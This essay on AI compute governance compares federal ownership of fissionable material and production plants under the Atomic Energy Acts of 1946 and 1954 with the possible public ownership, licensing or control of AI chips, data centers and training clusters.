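# Government ownership of fissile material under the Atomic Energy Act, and whether AI chips could be owned the same way

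## Fissile material, AI chips and the question of ownership

From 1946 to 1964, the federal government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the United States, and nearly all the plants that could make them. Congress set up this arrangement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A university, hospital or manufacturer could hold the material with permission from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency Congress created to run the program, but the government still owned it.

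Artificial intelligence has revived interest in the arrangement. Companies train the most capable AI systems on large numbers of specialized processors (AI chips), and people who study AI policy have compared those chips with uranium. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) devote an appendix to the analogy in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how governments might use control of hardware to govern AI. Their main point is that officials can identify, count and track computing hardware, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. Whether the state could own AI chips as it once owned uranium depends partly on what owning uranium achieved and partly on how closely chips resemble uranium.

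### Fission and the making of fissionable material

Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies. The variants are called isotopes, and each is identified by its total number of protons and neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium 238 and 0.7 percent uranium 235.

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium 235, the nucleus usually splits into two smaller ones, a process called fission. Fission releases tens of millions of times more energy per atom than burning does, along with two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If each fission leads to two more, about eighty rounds are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram. In a bomb each round takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes about a microsecond.

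Uranium 238 absorbs neutrons, mostly without splitting, so a chain reaction dies out in a lump of natural uranium of any size. A bomb therefore needs uranium with a far higher share of uranium 235, typically around 90 percent, while most power reactors run on 3 to 5 percent. Raising the share above the natural 0.7 percent is called enrichment.

Enrichment is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them using a weight difference of little more than 1 percent. In gaseous diffusion, the process the Commission came to rely on, operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it through porous barriers. Molecules that carry uranium 235 are lighter and move slightly faster, so they pass through slightly more often. Each barrier, or stage, can multiply the ratio of uranium 235 to uranium 238 by at most the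 square root of the ratio of the two molecular weights, √(352/349), or about 1.0043. That is a gain of less than half a percent. The ratio of uranium 235 to uranium 238 is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and 9 to 1 in uranium enriched to 90 percent, some 1,260 times higher. Even a perfect plant would need nearly 1,700 stages in a row to reach 90 percent, and real plants need more.

A bomb maker can avoid enrichment by using plutonium. A reactor can sustain a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium if a material such as graphite slows the neutrons down, because uranium 235 captures slow neutrons much more readily. Nuclei of uranium 238 absorb some of the neutrons and, over several days, turn into plutonium 239, which works in a bomb as uranium 235 does. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it from the uranium. But the bomb maker needs a large reactor and a plant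 that can process intensely radioactive fuel by remote control.

Making the fissile material was the hard step in building a bomb. The designers of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima were confident enough in its mechanism that they never tested a complete one beforehand, but they had lacked the uranium. Congress based the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on the same judgement. The Commission could lend material to outside users, but never enough for any one of them to build a weapon. Private laboratories could own equipment for making the material only if the equipment was too slow to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.

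Physicists now use "fissile" for nuclei that slow neutrons can split. The 1946 Act used the term "fissionable material", which covered plutonium, uranium enriched in isotope 235, and anything else the Commission found able to release substantial energy through a chain reaction. Congress put natural uranium and thorium, and their richer ores, in a separate category called source material.

### From the Manhattan Project to the Commission

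The first American plants for making fissionable material were military property. The Army's Manhattan Project built them during the Second World War, and private companies ran them under contract. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947) lists what the new agency inherited. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had three plants, one already idle, that each used a different method to separate uranium 235. Hanford, a reservation of nearly 400,000 acres in Washington State, produced plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico did mainly military research. Just before the transfer to the commission, the project had more than 5,000 employees, while its contractors, including General Electric and Tennessee Eastman, employed more than 50,000 people to operate the sites.

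The Act became law on August 1, 1946. The five commissioners first met on November 13, spent two weeks touring the sites, and took over at midnight on December 31. *Executive Order 9816* (1946) transferred to them all fissionable material that any federal agency owned, all atomic weapons and their parts, and the related plants, patents and contracts. A Department of Energy history describes the atomic establishment of early 1947 as little more than the remnants of the wartime organization.

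The Commission's list shows companies as operators of the production plants and the government as their owner. Private parties were unlikely to have held much fissionable material, because it came from a few enormous plants that the Army had built in secret. A list of government property cannot prove that they held none, and Congress promised just compensation, the payment that the Constitution requires when government takes private property, to anyone who did hold some. But when Congress gave the Commission title in 1946, it was mostly moving property from one federal agency to another, and few owners lost anything.

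### AI chips, training clusters and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a computer processes vast amounts of data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Running the finished model, such as to answer a user's question, is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of simple arithmetic on a huge scale. Graphics processors, first developed to draw images, proved good at doing many such calculations at once, and today's AI chips descend from them or follow the same principle.

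Compute is the calculating capacity of chips, or the amount of calculation a job uses. It is usually measured in operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip speed is given in operations per second, and the size of a training run in total operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both measures. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. No cluster sustains its full speed, so in practice this would take some weeks. Epoch AI,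 a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Chips differ in speed, so their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each type into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in the early 2020s. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

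A training cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to train one model together. Measured in H100-equivalents, the largest data center in Epoch AI's current data is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.475 million. A data center is not always one cluster, because operators can divide its chips among customers or run many jobs side by side, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes. The same chips can also switch between training and inference. Although a single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference used most AI compute overall. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used roughly half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. A government that took over such a company's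 chips to control training would also be taking over the hardware that serves about a billion users.

Different companies design, make, own and use the chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's designs account for much of the rest. None of the three manufactures its own chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the memory that sits beside the processor. Since a new factory takes years to build, these few firms in effect limit the number of chips, and in 2026 demand was well above that limit.

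The buyers are nearly as concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, though that figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), excludes smuggled chips. Many of the owners rent their chips to other companies. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of this compute from cloud companies, which sell the use of their computers over a network.

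### Five powers over a good

A government can control a good without owning it, and it can own a good that other people hold and use. Discussions of "nationalizing" compute often fail to distinguish ownership from control, possession and use. Comparing who held each of these powers over a kilogram of enriched uranium in 1950 with who holds them over a rack of AI chips (a cabinet with perhaps several dozen chips wired together) in 2026 helps to separate them.

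If a university kept a kilogram of fissile material in a safe for its experiments, the Atomic Energy Commission still legally owned it. The Commission could choose whether to charge for the loan, but it had to recall the material if the university broke the safety rules or used it for a purpose not disclosed in its application. A rack of AI chips may belong to Oracle, Amazon, or a joint venture between a technology company and outside investors. The developer training a model on the rack often owns none of it.

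Possession means physically holding something. The university's possession of the kilogram was legal only because the Commission had authorized it. Anyone who wants to use uranium must possess it, but people can use chips remotely. An engineer in Shanghai can train a model on a rack in Malaysia, so a rule about who may possess chips does not by itself determine who may use them.

Under a licence requirement, the owner keeps the good but needs official approval to do certain things with it. Congress chose this for natural uranium: a mining company could own its ore, but once the ore had been mined, the company needed a licence to transfer or export more than trivial amounts. A company also needed a licence to use enriched uranium for anything other than research or medical treatment. An American company needs no comparable approval to buy a rack of AI chips for a data center in Ohio, but an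 exporter needs approval to send the rack to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and began reviewing them case by case.

Since November 19, 2026, the licence requirement has also covered some rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data center providing significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 760 H100s. TPP is an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of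 operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. The rule is an attempt to cover remote users such as an engineer in Shanghai, whom a control on shipments to China alone would miss.

A duty to report gives the state only information. The company that enriched the kilogram at Oak Ridge had to file whatever reports the Commission thought appropriate and accept frequent inspections. The Commission could also require reports from people who mined, refined or shipped source material. For chips, the nearest American equivalent was the clause in Executive Order 14110 that made companies disclose the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters, defined by a computing threshold far above that of a single rack.

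Allocation is the power to decide who gets how much. The President fixed the quantity of fissionable material to be made each year, and the Commission divided it between its own needs and outside applicants, so our university got its kilogram only if the Commission chose to spare one. Companies allocate most chips, by price and long-term contract. CNAS reports that TSMC has reserved capacity for established customers such as Apple even at lower prices. But the government has started to allocate chips at the border without owning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chips such as the H200, required, among other conditions, that total shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register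 filing.

### The question

In 1946 Congress gave the Commission all five powers over enriched uranium and plutonium, but fewer over natural uranium. The Commission could license natural uranium, require reports on it, and buy or requisition supplies, but it did not automatically hold title. So even Congress did not think that control always required ownership, which raises the question of what ownership added for enriched uranium and plutonium.

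The case for government ownership of AI chips depends partly on which of the five powers the 1946 regime relied on, and which of them a government could apply to compute. Title may have been important, for example because it let the Commission take material back without a dispute over property rights. If so, a government that only licensed or counted chips would have weaker control over them than the Commission had over uranium. Alternatively, the Commission's control may have come from the ban on unauthorized possession and the government's monopoly of the plants, with title largely a legal form. In that case, the precedent gives little support for owning chips, and the practical problem is how to exercise the other powers over a good that private companies design, own and rent to one another.

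## Federal title to fissionable material and private possession by permission

Congress set out the rules on owning and lending fissionable material in section 5(a) of the 1946 Act.

### How title passed to the Commission

Congress declared that all rights in fissionable material under American jurisdiction, "now or hereafter produced", belonged to the Commission. The transfer needed no purchase, seizure or court order. A gram of plutonium made by a private laboratory in 1950 was federal property as soon as it existed. If the Commission decided that another substance was fissionable, existing stocks of it became federal property that day.

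Congress promised just compensation to people who owned fissionable material when the Act passed, to owners of any substance the Commission later classified as fissionable, and to laboratories that lawfully made material in privately financed research. Unlawful producers got nothing. The Commission set the amount, and an owner who found it too low received half of it and could sue for the rest of the material's value. If the Commission offered $100,000 and a court later valued the material at $150,000, the owner would get $50,000 at first and $100,000 after the judgment.

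A former owner could keep the material on the premises with the Commission's agreement, but only as a borrower, because under the Act "no person shall have any title in or to any fissionable material." Sixty days after the law took effect, it became a crime to possess or transfer the material without authorization. Congress banned private imports and exports outright and barred anyone from taking part in production abroad, directly or indirectly, so an American company could not escape the Act by building a plant in Canada. A willful violation carried up to five years in prison. The maximum rose to twenty years if the offender intended to help a foreign nation, and a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death if the offender intended to injure the United States.

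Congress defined "person" to include federal agencies other than the Commission, so being part of the government did not entitle the Army to hold plutonium. Either the Commission had to authorize it, or the President had to direct the Commission to hand the material over.

The government enforced its control mainly through the ban on possession. A prosecutor had to show that someone willfully held the material without authorization, no matter who owned it. Title mattered more for recovering the material afterwards. As owner, the government could take it back from a thief, or from someone who had bought it from the thief in good faith, without paying for it.

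### Loans to researchers, doctors and licensees

The Commission could lend fissionable material for research, for medical therapy, or for a use it had licensed. Congress also directed it to supply enough for "widespread independent research" as far as practicable, after providing for its own needs. It could not supply material to foreign governments, for use outside American jurisdiction, or to anyone whose possession of it the Commission considered harmful to national defense.

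No single borrower could obtain enough material for a bomb, but Congress set no limit on what several borrowers could hold together. It left the Commission to manage that risk when deciding how much to lend.

The recall rule left the Commission no discretion. If a physicist borrowed enriched uranium for one experiment and used it in another not listed in the application, the Commission had to take it back, even if the new experiment was harmless. Since the physicist had never owned the uranium, the government owed nothing for it.

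Industrial and commercial uses came under section 7, which set a much slower procedure. When a use became practical, the Commission had to send the President a report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then sent the report to Congress with recommendations, and the Commission could not issue a licence until Congress had been in session for another ninety days. Longer adjournments did not count, so the wait could last well over three months. The delay gave Congress time to pass a law against the use, though the Commission did not need congressional approval to issue a licence.

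Even then, a licensee's position was weak. The Commission could revoke a licence at any time. Its licences had to be nonexclusive, and licensees had to share technical data so that others could enter the field. If a licence threatened to foster a monopoly, the Commission had to refuse it or attach conditions.

Electric utilities could hardly use this procedure. Congress prohibited licences for activities that produced fissionable material in the process, and an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. The limit on loans also got in the way, since a large power reactor needs far more uranium 235 than a bomb does. These rules kept utilities from running reactors, which federal title to the fuel alone would not have done.

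### Source material, byproduct material and public land

Congress used weaker controls for source material and for a third category, byproduct material. Byproduct material was everything else that became radioactive when someone made or used fissionable material, such as the isotopes doctors use as tracers. The 1946 rules for the three categories compare as follows.

| | Fissionable material | Source material | Byproduct material |
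|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Commission, automatically | Usually private | No automatic federal title |
| How a private party obtained it | Loan from the Commission | Mining, or purchase under a licence | Distribution by the Commission |
| How the Commission could get it back | Compulsory recall after misuse | Purchase or requisition, with compensation | Compulsory recall after misuse |

Most byproduct material came from the Commission's own reactors, so the Commission usually owned it at first. It could give the material away or charge for it, and had to favor research and medicine. In its July 1956 semiannual report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) counted 3,279 users who had applied for radioisotopes. It had recently cut prices for biomedical and agricultural research by 80 percent.

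Source material normally stayed in private hands, but Congress reserved the uranium and thorium in public land for the United States, subject to existing claims. The Interior Department had to write this reservation into every later deed, lease or permit for such land. The holder could use the land as if the reservation did not exist, but if mining there yielded more than trivial amounts of source material, the material belonged to the Commission, which could demand delivery once it had been separated from the ore.

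The Commission then paid the costs of discovery, mining and processing plus a profit, but nothing for the value of the uranium in the ground. If it did not ask for delivery, the reservation lapsed. In effect, the government held an option to buy at cost plus profit. Congress also barred participants in the bomb project from using secret knowledge of deposits to stake their own claims.

### Private reactors and federal fuel

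Eight years later, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let companies own reactors if the Commission licensed them, for up to forty years at a time. Companies under foreign control could not get a licence. The Commission no longer had to observe the ninety-day wait before issuing commercial licences. It only had to find in writing that a type of reactor had practical value, and it could license research and demonstration reactors without that finding. Congress also dropped the reservation on public land and let holders apply for new deeds without it.

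Yet section 52 kept all special nuclear material, the new name for fissionable material, as the property of the United States, with the Commission acting as its agent. Congress called federal title "essential to the common defense and security" as long as the material was in the country. Every licence had to state that the United States kept title and that the licensee gained only the rights set out in the licence.

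The old rule, which kept each borrower below the amount needed for a bomb, became unworkable once power reactors arrived. The Commission now had to control what companies did with the material rather than how much they held, by setting terms that would prevent any user from building a bomb.

The government also held title to the plutonium that formed inside a private reactor. The reactor's owner had to accept a "fair price" for producing it, set by the Commission. The Commission had to consider the plutonium's value to the government and could also consider the cost of making it. It paid all licensed producers of the same material the same price, and could guarantee that price for up to seven years. So a utility could own its reactor and run it for profit, but it could not sell the plutonium to the highest bidder.

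The opening sections of the 1954 Act suggest that Congress could have regulated nuclear material without the government owning it. One reason Congress gave for regulation, that the government had to control how people used federal property, depended on ownership. But Congress also found that nuclear materials affected interstate commerce, and it applied that reason to privately owned ore as well as to federal fuel. A law based on interstate commerce could have imposed the same safety rules and inspections on privately owned enriched uranium.

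Keeping title had a large financial consequence. In February 1956 President Eisenhower announced that the government would make 40,000 kilograms of uranium 235 available over several years, half of it for use at home, mainly in power reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission valued the whole amount at $1 billion, or $25 per gram, using prices announced in 1955. The domestic half was therefore worth about $500 million, more than the $358 million that private and public organizations said they were prepared to spend on power reactors. Consolidated Edison of New York and Commonwealth Edison of Chicago planned their first large reactors without federal financial help, but the government would still own the fuel.

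Anyone who wanted enriched uranium for peaceful purposes had to lease it from the Commission, as the lawyer Charles Montange (1986) notes in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*. By 1963 the Commission feared that owning the nation's reactor fuel would tie up more and more federal money, which was one reason Congress ended compulsory ownership in 1964.

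### One reactor operator's lease

On March 17, 1960, the Commission and the Dutch government signed a lease for uranium to fuel a research reactor at Petten (reprinted in *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika*, in the Dutch treaty series, the *Tractatenblad*, 1965). The Dutch were to receive about 5 kilograms of uranium 235, in uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and expected to return about 4 kilograms two years later.

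The lessee paid a use charge of 4 percent a year on the value of the fuel. The Commission could change this rate to match the one it charged in the United States. The lessee also paid a consumption charge, equal to the value of the fuel delivered minus the value of the uranium and plutonium recoverable from the fuel returned.

The lease refers to the Commission's price list instead of stating a sum. In the late 1950s the Commission charged about $16 per gram of uranium 235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent, and somewhat more at higher enrichments. Using $16 for every gram gives a rough estimate of the bill for the two years.

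| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Use charge | 4% of $80,000, for two years | $6,400 |
| Consumption charge before plutonium credit | 1,000 grams at $16 | $16,000 |
| Total before transport and reprocessing | | $22,400 |

The plutonium credit would have been small at Petten, because highly enriched fuel contains little uranium 238. The Commission offered to buy plutonium from foreign reactors at $12 per gram, so 100 grams would have reduced the bill by $1,200. Power reactor fuel is mostly uranium 238 and produces much more plutonium, so the credit mattered more to a utility.

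The lessee carried nearly all the risk. If the Commission decided that reprocessing the spent fuel would cost more than the recovered material was worth, it gave no credit, and the consumption charge rose from $16,000 to the full $80,000. If fuel was lost, stolen or destroyed, the lessee had to pay its full value, and the use charge continued until it did. The Commission gave no warranty and required the Dutch to cover any liability arising from the fuel after delivery, including liability from owning it, even though the United States was the owner.

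Financially, the Dutch government was much like a buyer with a 4 percent loan. It paid for the fuel it used up, got credit for what was left, and bore the loss if something went wrong. But it could not transfer the fuel to unauthorized people, send it out of the Netherlands or assign the lease to anyone else.

An American utility would have paid more, but Congress required most of the same terms. Commercial licensees had to pay for both the use and the consumption of the fuel, and had to hold the government harmless for damage. In the Petten lease, title did little to change who bore the costs of the fuel, but it let the Commission decide where the fuel went next.

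### Federal title to an AI chip

If Congress declared AI chips federal property but let companies keep and use them on similar terms, the government would first have to pay for the chips, whereas it had made most of its uranium itself. A company with $10 billion of chips would receive compensation and then pay rent on the same chips.

The rent would consist mostly of depreciation. If the chips lost their value evenly over five years, the equivalent of the consumption charge would be $2 billion a year. A 4 percent use charge would add $400 million. If the company would otherwise have borrowed at 8 percent, the government would also be subsidizing it by about $400 million a year. A laboratory can measure how much uranium 235 remains in used fuel, but the government and the company would have to agree on how fast a chip loses value.

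In return for this expense, the government could recall chips more simply, by ending a company's lease and taking them without buying them again. But the government does not need to own something to have the power to recall it. Under the 1954 Act, the Commission had to recall byproduct material from a licensee who misused it, even if it had sold the material. The government may also have to pay when it recalls its own property. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could retake its own uranium from a private reactor, but it had to compensate the operator for any resulting damage. A company that lost its chips in the middle of a training run might have a similar claim.

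Recalling a chip also achieves less than recalling fuel. A reactor without fuel stops working, but a model trained on a recalled chip can run on other chips, and its developer may have copied the weights elsewhere. The government could prevent further use of that hardware, probably by changing who operated the data center, because removing the chips would leave its power and cooling equipment idle.

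Title would be more useful against resale. A company cannot normally sell what it does not own, so the government could reclaim a chip from a buyer several sales later, or from the creditors of a bankrupt data center. With a licensing rule alone, the government could punish an illegal sale, but it would need a further power, such as forfeiture, to take the chip from its new owner. Lenders could no longer take the chips as collateral. Title would not help officials find a missing chip or persuade a foreign court to return one.

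Chip rentals would cause more trouble than sales. A cloud company may rent the same chips to thousands of customers without moving them. Under the 1954 Act, licensees could transfer their rights to federal fuel only as the Act allowed. If the government applied such a rule strictly to chips, it would have to approve every customer or shut down the cloud business. If it exempted rentals, it would own the chips without controlling who used them.

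Owning the chips could leave the government worse off on liability, because someone harmed by an AI system might try to sue the chips' owner as well as the company running the system. The Petten lease made the lessee cover the owner's liabilities, and a chip lease could do the same. But Congress could instead leave the chips in private ownership and require the owner to carry insurance, and then the government would have no owner's liability to pass on.

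As owner, the government could reserve part of a cluster's time for its own work or favor certain users. The 1954 Act similarly required the Commission, when fuel was short, to favor applicants likely to contribute most to basic research, peaceful uses of atomic energy, or national economic and military strength. But in a declared war or emergency, Congress also let the Commission order privately owned reactors to operate, with compensation for damages. Congress could create a similar power over private data centers. Title would make the most difference when a lease expired, because the government could then give the chips to a new user without taking anything from the old one. After five years, though, the chips in this example would be worth almost nothing.

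## Federal ownership of production plants and their operation by contractors

A university could borrow enriched uranium from the Commission, but section 4 of the 1946 Act barred everyone except the Commission from owning "facilities for the production of fissionable material", apart from some research equipment that produced it slowly. Production included enriching uranium, making plutonium in a reactor and separating the plutonium from the used fuel. The Commission could requisition or condemn such a plant, or the land under it, if it paid just compensation.

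Processing natural uranium did not count as production. Private firms milled ore in their own plants, and others turned the Commission's uranium into feed for the federal plants at an agreed price per unit, according to the *Ninth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1951). Federal ownership of plants began at the point where natural uranium started to become bomb material.

### The bomb-scale exception

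A facility could stay in private hands only if it was useful for research and, in the Commission's opinion, could not produce enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The government therefore had to own even a research reactor if its output was large enough.

The second condition is a limit on output over time. If a facility can make *r* grams a day and a bomb takes *Q* grams, the operator needs *Q*/*r* days to make enough for one bomb, and the Commission had to decide whether that was a reasonable period. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A wartime reactor at Hanford, designed for 250 megawatts, could therefore make that much in less than a month. At the same rate, a 10-kilowatt reactor would take more than 1,600 years.

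Cases in between were harder to judge. A 1-megawatt reactor would take about sixteen years to make enough material for a bomb, and Congress did not say whether that was a reasonable time. Congress also did not fix the quantity of material in a bomb, so the Commission could lower the limit without a new law if weapon designers learned to use half as much plutonium. The test applied to a facility's potential output, so an owner could not escape it by promising to run a large reactor at low power.

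North Carolina State College in Raleigh built a reactor under the exception. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in October 1950. A month later it declassified information about low-power research reactors, reasoning that such reactors could not produce weapons or power. The college paid about $150,000 for the reactor itself, and the Commission agreed to lend up to a kilogram of uranium 235. The reactor started up on September 5, 1953, at 10 kilowatts. It was the first research reactor that an academic institution had designed, built and operated, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *State’s On-Campus Nuclear Reactor* (2016).

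The Commission controlled this reactor through its fuel. It did not own the reactor and did not have to license it, since Congress required no licence to build or acquire research equipment in the United States. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part II* (2014), an article on early reactor safety, the Commission agreed to supply the uranium only after the college had dealt with the main safety problems in the design. It then withheld delivery until the college had settled every remaining question and the reactor had passed a final inspection.

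### Licences for plants and their parts

Congress required a licence to manufacture, transfer or acquire a production facility, except for research. An engineering firm therefore needed a licence to build a reactor even if it did not plan to run it.

The Commission's rules, which took effect in November 1947, extended this control to parts and instruments. Class I consisted of reactors, isotope separation plants and the more powerful particle accelerators. Anyone who made or bought Class I equipment for a purpose other than research needed an individual licence. Anyone who already held such equipment, licensed or not, had sixty days to report its location, use and capacity, and who controlled it, unless they held it under an agreement with the Commission.

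Class II was a list of components and instruments, including Geiger counters, mass spectrometers and vacuum pumps at least 12 inches across. The Commission issued a general licence that let anyone make, buy and sell these items within the United States without applying, though it could still demand reports. Exporters had to apply for a specific licence. The list also included certain electrical resistors with high resistance, but the Commission exempted them once a manufacturer had built them into something harmless, such as a meter for measuring acidity.

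Congress and the Commission used different controls at different points in the supply chain. The government owned the finished plant and licensed the firms that built it. It did not regulate most trade in components until they reached the border.

### Companies in federal plants

Congress allowed the Commission to hire companies to run its plants, and the Commission hired some of the largest in the country. In 1950 Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and the Commission chose it to run a second one near Paducah, Kentucky. General Electric operated Hanford. Its contract also covered a laboratory in New York State and Richland, a town of 22,000 residents, including its houses and bus lines. DuPont, which had built and run Hanford during the war, agreed to design, build and operate a new complex on 200,000 acres beside the Savannah River in South Carolina.

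The Commission inherited the system of contractor operation from the Army. In 1947 it feared that replacing the contractors with government employees would slow or even stop production. It reconsidered direct operation several times when planning new projects, and each time concluded that an experienced company would do the work faster and more efficiently. The Senate committee that drafted the Act had also favored contracts, as a way to reconcile a government monopoly with private enterprise.

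The companies had little commercial stake in the product. The Commission reimbursed a plant operator's costs, paid an allowance for head-office expenses, sometimes added a fee, and bore the special risks of the work. General Electric could not sell plutonium or cut production when prices fell.

When the government wanted more material, the Commission's production division in Washington proposed output targets to its local office. The local office and the company divided each target among the facilities, and the company worked out what each of its departments had to do. A large increase could involve many hundreds of units of work. The company estimated the cost of each unit, and Washington then set a spending limit. Once work began, the company kept daily or weekly operating logs and reported its output and costs every month.

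The Atomic Energy Commission compared these companies to branch offices. At first, the company's employees, the Commission's staff and the government's General Accounting Office all checked the same expenses item by item. Starting in 1948, the Commission simplified this by paying money in advance into a special bank account, requiring the company to keep separate books for the federal work, and auditing the accounts instead of recalculating every bill.

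Formally, the Commission could control almost everything. A clause left over from the war in one production contract made all work subject to the responsible official's approval. The company needed permission to subcontract and had to accept frequent inspections. Its employees needed an FBI investigation and the Commission's clearance before they could see secret data. In practice, the Commission supervised routine plant operation lightly, because it had chosen the companies for their ability to run plants. It decided where to build, how much to make and how much to spend, and left the companies to organize the work and improve the process.

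### What ownership gave the government

Ownership let the government change operators without losing the plant. When General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, the government kept the reactors, the land and the plutonium. If DuPont had owned Hanford, the government would have had to buy or requisition the site before it could bring in another company.

But owning a plant did not give the government the skill to run it, as the Commission's fears in 1947 show. Changing operators could also damage scientists' confidence in the Commission. When Union Carbide took over the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, it promised to stress basic research. According to *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Commission by Hewlett and Duncan, many scientists still saw the choice of an industrial company as a sign of the Commission's inexperience.

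The system also favored the companies that took part in it. So much of the work was secret that others could not learn the technology, and the Commission admitted that its contractors had information their competitors lacked. It tried to spread this information by bringing in more firms and declassifying what it could.

By 1950 companies were asking to build reactors with their own money to produce both electricity and plutonium. Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison were among the first to sign agreements to study the idea, according to Physics Today's *AEC News* (1951). Such a commercial reactor would almost certainly have made too much plutonium to qualify for the research exception, so companies could not own one until Congress changed the law in 1954.

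### What corresponds to the plant in AI

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. Manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Similarly, miners and millers turn ore into a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant processes. In both cases, a government could monitor an input that is expensive and difficult to produce.

In a footnote, however, they point out that training happens on the chips, while the material being processed is data. On this reading, a chip is like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that separates isotopes in modern enrichment plants.

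| Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Training data |
| Centrifuge, or one stage of a diffusion plant | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data center |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model |

The footnote's version describes the process better, and it changes which part of the 1946 Act is relevant. Automatic federal title to fissionable material would correspond to federal title to trained models, and the rules for plants and their components would correspond to rules for data centers and chips. People who cite the Act as a precedent for owning chips "like uranium" are therefore relying on its rules for material, when its rules for plants and components are the closer parallel.

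The comparison still has weak points. One AI chip can do useful work alone, whereas a single diffusion stage is useless without the stages that follow. Enriched uranium also has fairly narrow uses, while people can apply a capable model to a great many tasks.

The most serious difference is that a model's weights can be copied over a network, while enriched uranium has to physically leave a plant in quantities that someone can weigh. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the public release of weights. A bomb design is often of little use to someone who has no fissile material, but published weights would let a person with moderate expertise skip the computation that training required. Even if the government owned every large data center in the country, it could still fail to contain the models developers had trained there.

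### Owning the factory, the chip or the cluster

A government that wanted to own the physical means of making AI models could take the chip factories, the chips or the training clusters.

| | Counterpart under the 1946 Act | What ownership would control | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Maker of plant equipment, under licence | The supply of new chips and their first buyers | Chips already sold, and how people use them |
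| AI chip | Component, mostly under a general licence | Resale and recovery of the hardware | What the chip computes, unless the lease restricts it |
| Training cluster | Production plant, in federal ownership | Access to the machines and the choice of operator | Copied weights, and training elsewhere |

Chip factories look attractive for federal ownership because there are so few of them. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, tries to control. But most advanced chips come from factories abroad, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan, and Congress cannot declare a Taiwanese factory federal property. The plants that mattered to Congress in 1946 were on American soil and already in federal hands. Congress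 could take the chip factories on American soil, but the government would then own a minority of the world's capacity and would still need the chipmakers' engineers and equipment from foreign suppliers to keep them running.

Federal ownership of every AI chip would reach further than ownership of the plants that make them, since it would also cover imported chips once they arrived. It would also go beyond what Congress did with the parts of bomb plants. Current American policy lets companies buy AI chips freely at home and requires licences for many exports, which is closer to how the Commission treated Geiger counters and vacuum pumps. A single chip in a hospital is also a poor target for a rule about dangerous models, because training a frontier model takes many chips working together.

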